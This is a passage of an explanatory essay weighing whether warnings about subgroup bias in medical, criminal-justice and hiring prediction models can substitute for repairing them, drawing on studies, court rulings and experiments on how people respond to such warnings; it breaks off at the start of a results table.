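# Whether disclosing a model's biases can replace fixing them in high-stakes decisions

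## What does it mean to disclose a model's bias, and what would it mean to fix it?

Hospitals, courts, police forces and employers use machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from past records, to estimate outcomes such as a patient's risk of dying or a defendant's risk of reoffending. These models often work better for some groups of people than for others. Researchers usually call this bias. A more exact name is subgroup disparity, which means a difference between groups in how well a model works or in which errors it makes. Developers who find a disparity can try to fix it, disclose it so that other people can take it into account, or do both. Disclosing it usually costs less. People disagree about whether disclosing a disparity can replace fixing it when someone's health, liberty or livelihood depends on the result.

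In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested three medical models and found that each served some groups of patients less well. They wrote that transparency "must not become a substitute for fairness", because people might then use largely unfair models uncritically and so reinforce existing inequalities. But they also wrote that a biased model with clear warnings "may still bring benefit in clinical practice", especially where doctors would otherwise have no decision support.

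Someone can consistently think that a model with a warning is better than no model today and that its makers still owe a better one. Roller and colleagues hold roughly this view, since they want the discovery of a disparity to prompt work on it. The problem arises if the work never happens and the warning stays in place for years. Their study offers no evidence about that situation, because they measured disparities but did not give any of the models to doctors, with or without a warning.

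### The intensive-care model

The starkest numbers come from a model that predicts, 48 hours after a patient is admitted to intensive care, whether they will die in hospital. It uses vital signs, demographic details and admission notes from a US hospital. Roller and colleagues trained it on data from about 14,000 patients and tested it on another 3,099, of whom 359 died. It scored 0.61 for area under the precision-recall curve on the whole test set, but 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women.

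The model gives each patient a risk score, and someone chooses a threshold above which a patient counts as high-risk. Precision is the share of flagged patients who go on to die. Recall is the share of dying patients whom the model flags. With a low threshold, the model flags nearly everyone who will die but also many people who won't, so recall is high and precision is low. Raising the threshold generally lowers recall and raises precision. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold produces a curve, and the area under it summarizes the model's performance in a single number, with 1 being a perfect score.

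To test the gaps between groups, Roller and colleagues redrew their test patients at random 1,000 times and checked how often one group's score beat another's. The model did significantly better for White patients (0.62) than for Black patients. The differences between men and women, White and Hispanic patients, and White and Asian patients were not significant. They report no test for Black women, the group with the lowest score. These results rest on small numbers. The test set held 270 Black patients, of whom 24 died, and the 95 percent interval for the model's score for them runs from 0.23 to 0.63.

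The baseline for these scores also differs between the two groups. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a model guessing at random scores the share of positive cases in the data. Here that share is the death rate, which is about 0.11 for the White patients in the test set and 0.09 for the Black patients. Some of the gap therefore reflects the lower death rate rather than a worse model, but it is hard to say how much. On a scale from random guessing to perfection, the model scores 0.57 for White patients and 0.40 for Black patients, which is still a large difference. Dividing each score by its baseline instead gives 5.5 and 5.1, which is hardly any difference. The significance test used the raw scores, so it cannot separate the two effects.

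Roller and colleagues also report a more common measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived. It is 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. The model is probably worse for Black patients, but a warning that gave only "0.45 against 0.62" would imply more precision than the data support.

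### Which errors, and for whom

A warning that a model has a low area under the ROC curve for Black patients would not help a doctor much. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, argue that a clinician who has just received an alert cannot act on this measure. A low area could mean that the model misses deaths among Black patients or that it raises false alarms. To compensate, a doctor would have to adjust the model's risk estimates for these patients upward in the first case and downward in the second.

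The doctor needs to know the error rates at the threshold in use. The invented counts below describe a model that flags patients at high risk of death in two groups of equal size.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Died, flagged | 90 | 48 |
| Died, not flagged | 30 | 32 |
| Survived, flagged | 88 | 92 |
| Survived, not flagged | 792 | 828 |
| Recall (flagged share of those who died) | 75% | 60% |
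| False negative rate (missed share of those who died) | 25% | 40% |
| False positive rate (flagged share of survivors) | 10% | 10% |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who died) | 51% | 34% |
| Accuracy (share of all patients classed correctly) | 88% | 88% |

The model misses 25% of the deaths in group A and 40% of those in group B, but this disparity doesn't show up in its accuracy, which is the same for both groups.

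Precision is lower in group B partly because the model misses more of the deaths there and partly because there are fewer deaths to find. Suppose a developer raised recall in group B to 75 percent and kept the false positive rate at 10 percent. The model would then flag 60 patients who die and 92 who survive, for a precision of 39 percent, still well below group A's 51 percent. The developer and a critic could disagree about whether the disparity was gone and both be right, because the answer depends on which measure they use.

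So a disclosure has to say which error rate it reports, and that choice can favor one group's interests over another's. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of surveillance, where the people watching want few false negatives so that they don't miss anyone, while the people being watched want few false positives. Formal definitions of fairness also differ in which error rates they compare. The invented model fails both "equality of opportunity", which requires equal false negative rates across groups, and "equality of odds", which requires equal false positive rates as well.

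### Who hears about it

A decision based on a model's output involves the developer who builds the model, the deployer who puts it to use, the decision-maker who acts on its output, and the person whom the decision affects. A disclosure is any statement by the developer or deployer, to any audience, that a disparity exists. A warning is a disclosure addressed to the decision-maker, and it is the only kind that could change the decision being made.

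Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages that accompanies a released model. Its nine sections cover the model's basic details, its intended use, the factors that might affect performance, the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. In the results section, which was the new part, they wanted figures for each group and for intersections of groups, such as older women, along with the decision threshold and the reasons for choosing it. They intended the card for nearly everyone, from engineers and purchasers to policymakers and people affected by the model, who might use it to seek a remedy.

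*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) says a card should follow a review that has found the model's foreseeable benefits greater than its foreseeable risks, so the card is not a licence to release a flawed model. It also concedes that a card's reliability depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and recommends outside audits as well. Later work has found the format inadequate for newer systems. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers 5,816 models, reports systematic gaps in what developers publish.

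Medicine has versions meant for use at the bedside. Sendak and colleagues designed a one-page "Model Facts" label for front-line clinicians, modeled on food and drug labels, with a section for warnings. In practice, according to Heming, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking bias*, such labels often give only the average performance over all patients, which hides any disparity between groups. Roller and colleagues propose a package insert with results by group, an overview of the training data and a disclaimer for groups the data probably underrepresent. They take the idea in part from Ott and Dabrock (2022), who propose in *Transparent human* that an independent and diverse audit team supply the information and that patients see it as well as doctors. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use. Spagnolli,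 Tolomini and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in healthcare AI*, count twelve items in these instructions, including performance for specific groups.

Courts can write the warning themselves, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *State v. Loomis* (2016) for COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The court ordered that sentencing judges who receive a COMPAS score also receive a written advisory that some studies question how the tool treats minority offenders.

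The natural readers of a published bias audit are job applicants and the public. New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. Employers must also post a summary with selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The audit law requires employers to disclose these results but not to fix any bias they show. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), the law does not require an employer to stop using a tool or take any other specific action if the audit seems to show a disparate impact, although anti-discrimination law still applies.

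### What counts as repair

A repair reduces the disparity, or the harm from it, by changing the model, its data, its threshold or its scope of use. The main kinds of repair differ a good deal in cost and in what they can achieve.

- New data. Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for a smile detector showed that the model too often labelled older men as smiling, and they suggested further training on pictures of older men. More data may not be enough for the intensive-care model. Black patients made up 9 percent of its records, and it still did worse for them than for Asian patients (2 percent) or Hispanic patients (3 percent).
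- A new prediction target. Heming and colleagues recall a commercial algorithm that rated Black patients as needing less care than White patients with similar conditions. It used the cost of care as a stand-in for health, and less money had often gone on Black patients. The remedy for that kind of fault is to predict illness and not spending.
- Retraining. The first version of Perspective, a tool that scores comments for toxicity, handled comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" badly. Its makers applied bias-reduction techniques, and by version 5 performance was more even.
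- A changed threshold. In the invented example, a lower cut-off for group B would catch more of its deaths at the price of more false alarms. The model gets no better at telling patients apart; one kind of error replaces another.
- A narrower scope. The deployer stops using the model where it is known to do badly. A finer-grained version is deferral, a rule by which the model gives no output in unreliable cases and leaves them to a person.
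- Withdrawal. The disparity goes, and so does whatever good the model was doing.

Even choosing among retrained models can widen the gap between groups. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that when one group has far fewer positive cases than another, the correction that most improves the overall area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) will almost certainly be within the group with more positive cases. The paper also simulates two groups, with positive rates of 5 percent and 1 percent, and repeatedly keeps whichever candidate has the highest AUPRC. The 5 percent group gained, and in the more realistic of the set-ups, the ranking of people in the 1 percent group got worse. The paper advises against using AUPRC at all where fairness between groups matters. AUPRC is also the measure that makes the intensive-care gap look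 so large.

Developers can also adjust a model for the wrong group. Heming and colleagues describe a mammography model that does worse on dense breast tissue, which is more common among Asian and Black women. If a developer adjusted its predictions by race, Asian and Black women with low-density tissue would get more false positives, and White women with dense tissue would still be underdiagnosed. The developer should adjust by density instead, but a disclosure that reported results only by race would point towards adjusting by race.

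The difference between a warning and a repair is smaller than the words suggest. Sendak and colleagues drew up a label for a model that predicts sepsis, warning clinicians not to use it in intensive care without further evaluation. If the hospital's software stopped showing the score for intensive-care patients, it would turn that warning into a repair.

### Two ways to substitute

Roller and colleagues say that transparency must not become a substitute. This could mean either of two things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

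Substitution in fact happens when an organisation discloses a disparity and, because it has done so, drops or delays a repair it would otherwise have made. Testing whether this has happened means comparing what developers and deployers did after disclosing a disparity with what others did who knew of a similar one and kept quiet. An unrepaired model with a warning is weak evidence of substitution, because the organisation might not have repaired it anyway, or no repair may have been available. New York's audit law leaves room for substitution in fact, but its wording is not evidence that any employer has dropped or delayed a repair because it disclosed a disparity.

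Substitution in justification happens when someone treats disclosure as sufficient, as when a hospital believes it has done its part by telling its doctors about a model's bias. Whether that is right is partly a moral and legal question about what people owe to those whom a model serves badly, so counting repaired models could not settle it. Ott and Dabrock (Dabrock is also an author of *One Size Fits None*) argue that transparency alone is not an adequate response to unfairness. They borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's point that an unjust regime can be perfectly transparent and still be just as evil.

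But the justification also depends on facts, including what decisions people would make without the model and whether decision-makers who read a warning decide any better. If doctors ignore the warning, patients in the disadvantaged group bear the same errors as before, and the hospital can no longer defend itself by saying that its doctors correct for those errors.

Whether a company fixes a bias is a separate question from whether it accepts a duty to fix it. A company might repair its model promptly while its lawyers insist that a warning would have been enough. Another might sincerely agree that it owes a repair but never make one. Heming and colleagues try to rule out both relying on a warning alone and putting off the repair indefinitely. They write that developers who cannot reduce a bias must at least tell the user about it, and that someone must deal with it before the model is widely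 used. On that view, a warning is a temporary fallback, which leaves the problem of who enforces the deadline once a hospital has come to rely on the model.

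## Can a biased model with a warning be better than no model?

A hospital that rejects a biased model still has to diagnose patients. Its doctors will still miss some diagnoses, and they may miss more in some groups than in others. So a disparity between subgroups isn't by itself a reason to reject a model. People who defend using such models ask whether patients would do better without them, and they judge by the decision a person makes after seeing the model's output. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) states that clinicians may tolerate unfair outputs if, and only if, the final decisions are fair.

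Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, use a simple case to compare a biased model with no model. Human graders who screen people with diabetes for eye disease catch 90 percent of the cases that need a specialist. An algorithm would catch 97 percent in one ethnic group and 100 percent in everyone else. It would create a gap between the groups but still catch more cases in the worse-served group than the graders do. A clinic that refused it for the sake of equality would miss seven more of every hundred cases in that group and ten more of every hundred in everyone else. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means closing a gap by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

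They then change one number. If the algorithm catches only 89 percent in the worse-served group, that group is slightly worse off than it was with the graders. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that every theory of justice they consider would now object to using the algorithm on everyone, including theories with no interest in equality as such. A utilitarian, who cares only about total well-being, would object because the clinic could do better by using the algorithm for the other patients and leaving this group to the graders. A libertarian would object because patients expect at least the normal standard of care, and a doctor who quietly gives them less deceives them. (Telling the patients would weaken the libertarian's objection but not the utilitarian's.)

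Comparison with no model justifies using a model with a disparity only if each group does at least as well as it did without the model, and an average over all patients can't establish that.

Delaying a model's release can also harm people, although that harm usually goes unnoticed. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, point out that melanoma, a skin cancer, kills almost 8,000 people a year in the United States. If a tool could catch some of those cancers earlier in light-skinned patients, holding it back until it worked equally well on dark skin would lead to preventable deaths. The number depends on how well the tool works, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

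### A thousand patients

Suppose that 1,000 people have a disease, 800 of them in group A and 200 in group B. Doctors working alone detect 70 percent of cases in each group. The table gives hypothetical results for four options.

| | Detected in A (of 800) | Detected in B (of 200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without the model | 560 (70%) | 140 (70%) | 700 |
| Doctors follow the model uncritically | 680 (85%) | 120 (60%) | 800 |
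| Doctors heed a warning and ignore the model for B | 680 (85%) | 140 (70%) | 820 |
| Doctors use a repaired model | 680 (85%) | 160 (80%) | 840 |

Even uncritical use of the model finds 100 more sick people than using no model. It detects 120 more in group A but 20 fewer in group B, and a hospital that tracked only the total would record a success. The total would increase as long as group B made up less than 60 percent of the sick, so a model could harm most of the patients it was used on and still improve the hospital's overall figures.

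Detections in group B could be given more weight, perhaps because its members are already worse off, but they would have to count for more than six times as much as those in group A before uncritical use came out worse than no model. Few people would weight them that heavily, and there is no need to agree on a weight, since the third row is better for group B and no worse for group A. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* rejects the trade on other grounds, arguing that better aggregate outcomes aren't enough if the people left worse off come disproportionately from groups that already bear the most injustice.

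Compared with uncritical use of the model, a warning that is followed perfectly therefore adds 20 detections, all in group B. But this only returns group B to the 140 detections it had without a model, while group A moves 15 percentage points ahead. Only repairing the model leaves both groups better off than having no model.

These figures assume that doctors follow the warning perfectly. If they remember it for only nine in ten group B patients, the hospital detects 138 cases in that group, two fewer than without the model. Doctors might also start distrusting the model for everybody. If they ignored it for one in six group A patients, they would miss 20 more cases in that group, which would cancel the whole benefit of the warning. Experiments are needed to show how doctors actually respond, but group B bears the risk. Even with quite careless use, the hospital as a whole still detects more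 than 700 cases, while group B can at best do as well as it would without the model.

The table assumes that a doctor either follows the model or ignores it, but a warning could allow a third option. A doctor who knew that the model's typical mistake in group B was to miss sick people could act on its positive results and disregard its negative ones. That doctor would find every sick person they find now, plus any whom only the model detects, but would also have more false alarms. So a warning could lift group B above its baseline if it described the errors precisely enough and the hospital could afford the extra follow-up.

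### An experiment in child protection

A randomised trial in a Colorado county provides evidence that a distrusted tool can be better than no tool. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report on the trial, which they ran for 17 months from November 2020 and which covered 4,681 children. The team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child in randomly chosen families, but saw no score for the other families. A family kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

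The score estimated how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years. The model was trained on about 500,000 past cases, mostly on records of a family's earlier contact with the agency. It used neither the child's race nor the new allegation. Such models can inherit bias from the past decisions they are trained on, and Grimon and Mills report that some US states have held back from adopting them for that reason. The county's workers could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

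The agency's own decisions might distort its case files, so Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into one index, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations when the tool was available (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, or about three per hundred children, but this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). All six measures improved, though none was significant by itself. The teams chose different families to investigate but did not investigate more than before. This is decent evidence of a benefit, but one more trial could easily change the estimate.

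The results for disparities are weaker. Without the tool, the harm index was higher for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families. The estimated gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller with the tool, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after tracing it to an error in a software command. They say their estimates mostly rule out the possibility that the tool widened gaps by ethnicity, sex or income. They are more cautious about race because the sample included only 170 Black children.

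The trial also found racial bias in decisions made without the tool. Black children were nearly twice as likely as other children to face an investigation, even at the same risk score. Among children with below-median scores, the difference was 60 percentage points when teams worked without the tool and nearly disappeared when they used it. The effect is probably overestimated, because it is so large and some comparisons include as few as 23 children. But if even part of it is real, withholding the tool would have exposed some Black families to investigations they should not have faced, and investigations can be intrusive and traumatic.

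These results don't justify basing the county's decisions on the model alone. Grimon and Mills estimated that if the agency had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the tool. Workers with the tool instead investigated high-scoring children about as often as before, but picked out the ones in more danger, apparently by reading the new allegation in light of the family's history. People who have information the model lacks can make good use of a score that would be unfair as the sole basis for a decision.

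The experiment compares a tool with no tool. It does not test warnings, because every team with access to the score had the same training, which covered what the score left out, and the researchers did not vary what workers heard about bias. The Colorado score also differs from the intensive-care model in *One Size Fits None*. It tracked later harm in a similar way across the groups that Grimon and Mills examined, so its users did not have to correct for a known gap in accuracy. The trial supports the baseline argument fairly well, but offers much less support for the claim that a warning makes a disparity safe.

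### Using the model only where it works

If a warning can at best persuade doctors to ignore the model for group B, the hospital could get the same 820 detections by never showing them the model's output for that group, without relying on doctors remembering the warning. Vandersluis and Savulescu call this approach selective deployment. They compare it with delayed deployment, in which everyone waits until the model works for all groups, and expedited deployment, in which everyone gets it as soon as it works for most.

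The easier case is a University of Cambridge tool that predicts how women with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. The researchers built it with data from almost a million women and left men out. About one man has the disease for every 100 women who do, and it differs enough between the sexes that predictions from women's data could mislead men and their doctors. Withholding the tool would have harmed women without helping any men.

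Melanoma is a harder case, because past injustice may partly explain why data from dark-skinned patients are so scarce. The example is DermAssist, an app for identifying skin conditions that Google released in Europe in 2021. The underlying model covered 26 conditions and was trained on 16,530 samples, 46 of which showed the darkest of the six standard skin types, as did one of the 4,146 samples used to validate it. Google said that it had gathered more data before the launch. Nobody has published figures on how the app performs in real use, so Vandersluis and Savulescu can't tell whether it helped or harmed dark-skinned users, and their argument is conditional.

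They say Google should offer the app to everyone, with accurate information about its error rates for each group, if its errors are mostly false alarms on dark skin that send more people to a specialist in time. But if the app does dark-skinned users more harm than good, for instance by telling them that a melanoma is harmless, it should be available only to light-skinned users while the developer urgently collects more data. The developer would have to tell the excluded patients why, and those patients should get easier and cheaper access to doctors in the meantime.

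So even the main advocates of exclusion prefer a warning when the worse-served group gains on balance from having the model. That criterion seems right, and it also rules out the second row of the table, since Vandersluis and Savulescu refuse to treat harm to an underrepresented group as "collateral damage" in pursuing benefits for others.

Selective deployment requires a hospital to tell the groups apart, which is simple enough for men and women with breast cancer. It is harder when the worst-served patients belong to a combination of groups, or to a group that nobody recorded. In the intensive-care model, Black women had the lowest score, and a rule based only on sex or only on race would not single them out. Software can try to detect unfamiliar cases, but Vandersluis and Savulescu cite technical work suggesting that such detection may be unreliable. Where exclusion can't work, they lean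 towards delaying the model for everyone.

Another option is to give underrepresented patients error rates specific to their group and let them make an informed decision. This requires the model to be accurate enough to be useful for those patients, and someone has to estimate that accuracy from sparse data. Often there is too little data to write a precise warning for the patients who need it most. With only one validation sample of the darkest skin, the developer could honestly have told patients with that skin tone little more than that it didn't know how accurate the model was for them.

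Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, counter the proposal with "equitable deployment", which holds a model to a standard of parity between groups. Their more damaging objection is that the usual performance measures miss much of what happens in real clinics, so developers announce too early that a model works. They want a silent period first, in which the model runs on real patients and nobody acts on its output. If they are right, a hospital may not know whether its model detects 85 percent in group A, and the benefit meant to justify the disparity could be overstated. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede a similar point about DermAssist, describing its benefit to light-skinned patients as postulated and not proven.

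Vandersluis and Savulescu raise the levelling-down objection here too, arguing that anyone who would deny a melanoma app to light-skinned patients should, by the same logic, deny the Cambridge tool to tens of thousands of women. They accept that disadvantaged groups deserve priority, but follow the philosopher Derek Parfit in holding that a large enough benefit to others can outweigh that priority. This argument is persuasive against a permanent veto but less so against a short delay, particularly when the developer is Google, which they acknowledge could presumably afford to collect representative samples.

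In *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025) say that selective deployment has an "obvious fairness cost" and would rather adjust the tool for the group it underdiagnoses than exclude that group. (They work at GSK.ai, as Vandersluis does, so both sides of this disagreement include people from industry.) They cite as precedent a bowel cancer test that measures blood in stool and misses more cancers in women. The UK applies one cut-off, 120 micrograms per gram, to both sexes. Sweden uses 40 for women and 80 for men, and as a result finds more equal proportions of their cancers but does more colonoscopies that turn out to be clear. Abdulrahman and Trengove recommend such adjustments only where the follow-up is low-risk and a person checks the result. Where those conditions hold, a hospital that excludes group B, or warns its doctors to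 ignore the model for B, is passing up the option in the fourth row of the table.

The last worry is that a temporary exclusion may become permanent. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), including Vandersluis, warn in *Generalization* that selective deployment could propagate injustice if it consistently excluded people from already marginalised groups. Vandersluis and Savulescu admit that some very small groups may never get an algorithm, and that a company might sell a version for the majority with a vague promise of a better one later. They want regulators to check that there is a good scientific reason for leaving a group out and that the company carries out its plan to include it. A model with a warning needs the same supervision, because in both cases the pressure to make the model work for everyone else weakens once most patients are benefiting.

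### What a warning can't do

Hummel and Braun (2020), in *Just data?*, consider simply warning decision-makers that a medical system may be biased. They think this would solve only part of the problem, for two reasons.

First, decision-makers may not be able to discount a biased output correctly, even if they try. If one patient in 20 has the disease and the model in the table wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy people in each group, a patient in group A has a 0.9 percent chance of being ill after a negative result, while a patient in group B has a 2.3 percent chance. A doctor could not work out these chances from the model's error rates alone, even if a warning gave them, because the chances also depend on how common the disease is.

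This objection is serious, but better information would answer much of it. A developer with enough data on group B could print the two probabilities next to the result, but might also be able to use that data to improve the model.

Hummel and Braun's other objection applies even if every doctor reads the warning and responds perfectly. They imagine a safeguard model that looks for malignant moles a doctor has overlooked. If the model was trained mainly on images of fair skin, a patient's skin colour will affect the chance that it catches a cancer their doctor missed. Suppose doctors find 70 percent of cancers in both groups, and the safeguard then catches half of the ones they missed in group A but only a tenth in group B. Detection rises to 85 percent in A and 73 percent in B. Nobody is worse off, so the baseline argument for using the safeguard is about as strong as it could be.

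Yet the warning is almost useless to group B. The disparity consists of cancers that neither the doctor nor the model noticed, so there is no misleading alert for the doctor to discount. A clinic could respond to the warning by having a second doctor examine every patient in group B. That might well close the gap, but the improvement would come from the second doctor, and the clinic would have to pay for the extra examinations.

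## Do people decide differently when they are told a model is biased?

The Wisconsin Supreme Court assumed that judges would decide differently if they were told about a model's bias. In *State v. Loomis*, a defendant argued that a judge had denied him due process by considering his COMPAS score, among other things, before ruling out probation. The court rejected the argument in 2016 but required a written advisement with every score. It said the advisement would help judges decide how much weight to give the score, but cited no test of whether it would.

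The advisement contains five cautions:

- The company behind COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside knows how it weighs the factors or works out the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
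- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- The tool was meant to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

Only the third caution concerns a subgroup disparity, and it is vague. Elsewhere in the opinion, the court cites an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The analysis found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than White ones, and wrongly rated White defendants as low risk more often than Black ones. The company behind COMPAS disputed this. The advisement omits both the findings and the dispute, so a judge learns which way the scores might be wrong, but not by how much or whether they are wrong.

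The court also barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. These limits restrict the tool's use, so they are closer to a fix than to a warning.

The case is no evidence that the cautions work, because the trial judge had not known about them and said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to also evaluate the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that lawyers for both sides had few answers when the court asked how COMPAS worked.

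### Testing the court's warning

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's assumption in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to judge 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The Wisconsin warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend and how confident they felt. But the warnings didn't change bail decisions, and participants got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

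The researchers then varied the conditions to see if the warnings would work better. They rewrote the warnings in plain language and added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. They showed some people the prediction from the start, while others had first decided without it. They also used more cases of violent crime. None of this made much difference. Telling participants after each case whether they had been right, and paying them for being right, had a small effect that was only weakly significant.

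When the researchers added strong graphical warnings to the feedback and the payments, people followed the model's advice less, but they did so in the cases where it was closer to the truth. The warnings lowered their trust without helping them see where the model was wrong.

Another experiment used only the sentence about minority offenders. It divided 225 online workers into three equal groups and showed them profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County. The group that saw only the profiles predicted reoffending correctly in 54.2 percent of cases, compared with 51.0 percent for the group that also saw the COMPAS scores and 53.5 percent for the group that saw the scores with that sentence underneath as a warning. Neither the scores nor the warning made a significant difference. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the warning.

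Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether this warning worked. Someone who took it seriously would be more suspicious of a high score for a Black defendant. They might then wrongly label fewer Black defendants as future offenders but miss more who did reoffend, leaving the total number of mistakes almost unchanged. The researchers would have had to compare error rates by race to detect that change.

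Another problem with testing warnings on bail and reoffending cases is that people often take little notice of the machine's advice to begin with. In an earlier experiment without the Wisconsin warnings, reported in Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, saw a computer's prediction, and could then change their answer. They did so in only 7 percent of cases, according to a review of the field by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), *Man and Machine*. Showing participants afterwards whether the advice had been right didn't make them more likely to follow it, nor did paying them for accuracy, but paying them to follow the advice did.

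If advice has little influence on people's decisions, a warning can't reduce that influence much. The null result on bail decisions may therefore be due as much to the advice having little influence as to the warning being ineffective. Even the participants in the 2019 experiment had some warning, since the researchers kept reminding them that the program was right for only 68 percent of defendants.

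Scores can have a large effect on people's estimates, though. After testing the sentence about minority offenders, the researchers ran a follow-up in which some participants saw COMPAS scores three points lower than the real ones and others saw scores three points higher, within the limits of the scale. On average, the first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.9 and the second group rated the same defendants at 6.0. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means that people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. Nobody in the follow-up saw a warning, so we can't tell from it whether a warning would weaken the effect.

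An estimate can change a lot without changing a yes-or-no decision, because most cases aren't close to the threshold. Many public policy decisions also have to balance risk against competing goals, so Green and Chen (2020) argue that more accurate predictions of risk need not lead to better decisions. A judge who lowers a defendant's estimated risk after reading a warning may still refuse bail for a reason unrelated to the score.

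### When the advice is persuasive

Biased advice had a much stronger effect in a study of hospital clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. An ordinary model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11. One of the biased models rated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia.

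Some of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. The maps were meant to reveal the bias by highlighting regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy still fell by 9 points, compared with 11 without the maps, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody had told the clinicians that the model was biased, so the experiment shows how much harm a warning would need to prevent but doesn't test whether a warning could prevent it.

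The wording of a biased model's advice can strongly affect people's decisions. In *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and asked them whether to send medical help or the police. Without advice, the race and religion of the man in crisis did not affect their decisions. When a biased model recommended calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men, both groups became more likely to choose the police for those men. But when the same model only flagged calls for risk of violence, without recommending a response, their decisions remained unbiased.

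Rewording the output therefore removed the effect of the bias without anyone mentioning it. The change is easy to make and doesn't depend on people remembering a warning. It may not work everywhere, because a flag still passes on the model's mistake, and people in other settings may act on it. But there is some support from real courts. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes how adding bail recommendations changed judges' decisions even where the predictions of risk stayed the same.

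People choosing job applicants were even more compliant. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, University of Washington, 2025), 528 people picked candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. With no AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favored one race, people followed them up to 90 percent of the time. Bias fell by about 13 percent when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations. The test prompts people to think about their own prejudices rather than warning them about a model's.

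These experiments used made-up cases, so a wrong diagnosis hurt no one. People might be more careful with a real patient, or they might be busier and check less. Still, clinicians did no better than laypeople at resisting the hotline model, so professional training alone seems a poor safeguard.

### Explanations and disclosures together

Developers often suggest showing users why a model made a prediction. If a loan officer can see that an applicant's gender counted against her, the officer could in theory correct for that. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They then tested what happens when people are also told that the model is biased.

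The 350 participants predicted whether people applying for small loans would repay on time. Each participant saw ten applicants with the model's predictions, then received a disclosure, then saw ten more. The model predicted that 60 percent of the men would repay on time but only 40 percent of the women. In some conditions the bias was direct, because the model used gender itself. In the others it was indirect, because the model used the applicant's university instead of gender and marked down applicants from women's colleges. Researchers call a feature like this a proxy.

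Everyone received a disclosure that the model accepted women at about 65 percent of the rate for men, below the 80 percent that US anti-discrimination guidance uses as a rule of thumb. Some participants with the indirectly biased model also saw a chart of which colleges were associated with women. Participants who got explanations saw bars showing how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction.

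The researchers measured fairness as the share of women who participants thought would repay, divided by the same share for men. The table gives the significant changes in that ratio.

| What participants received | Model used gender | Model used college as a proxy |
|---|---|---|
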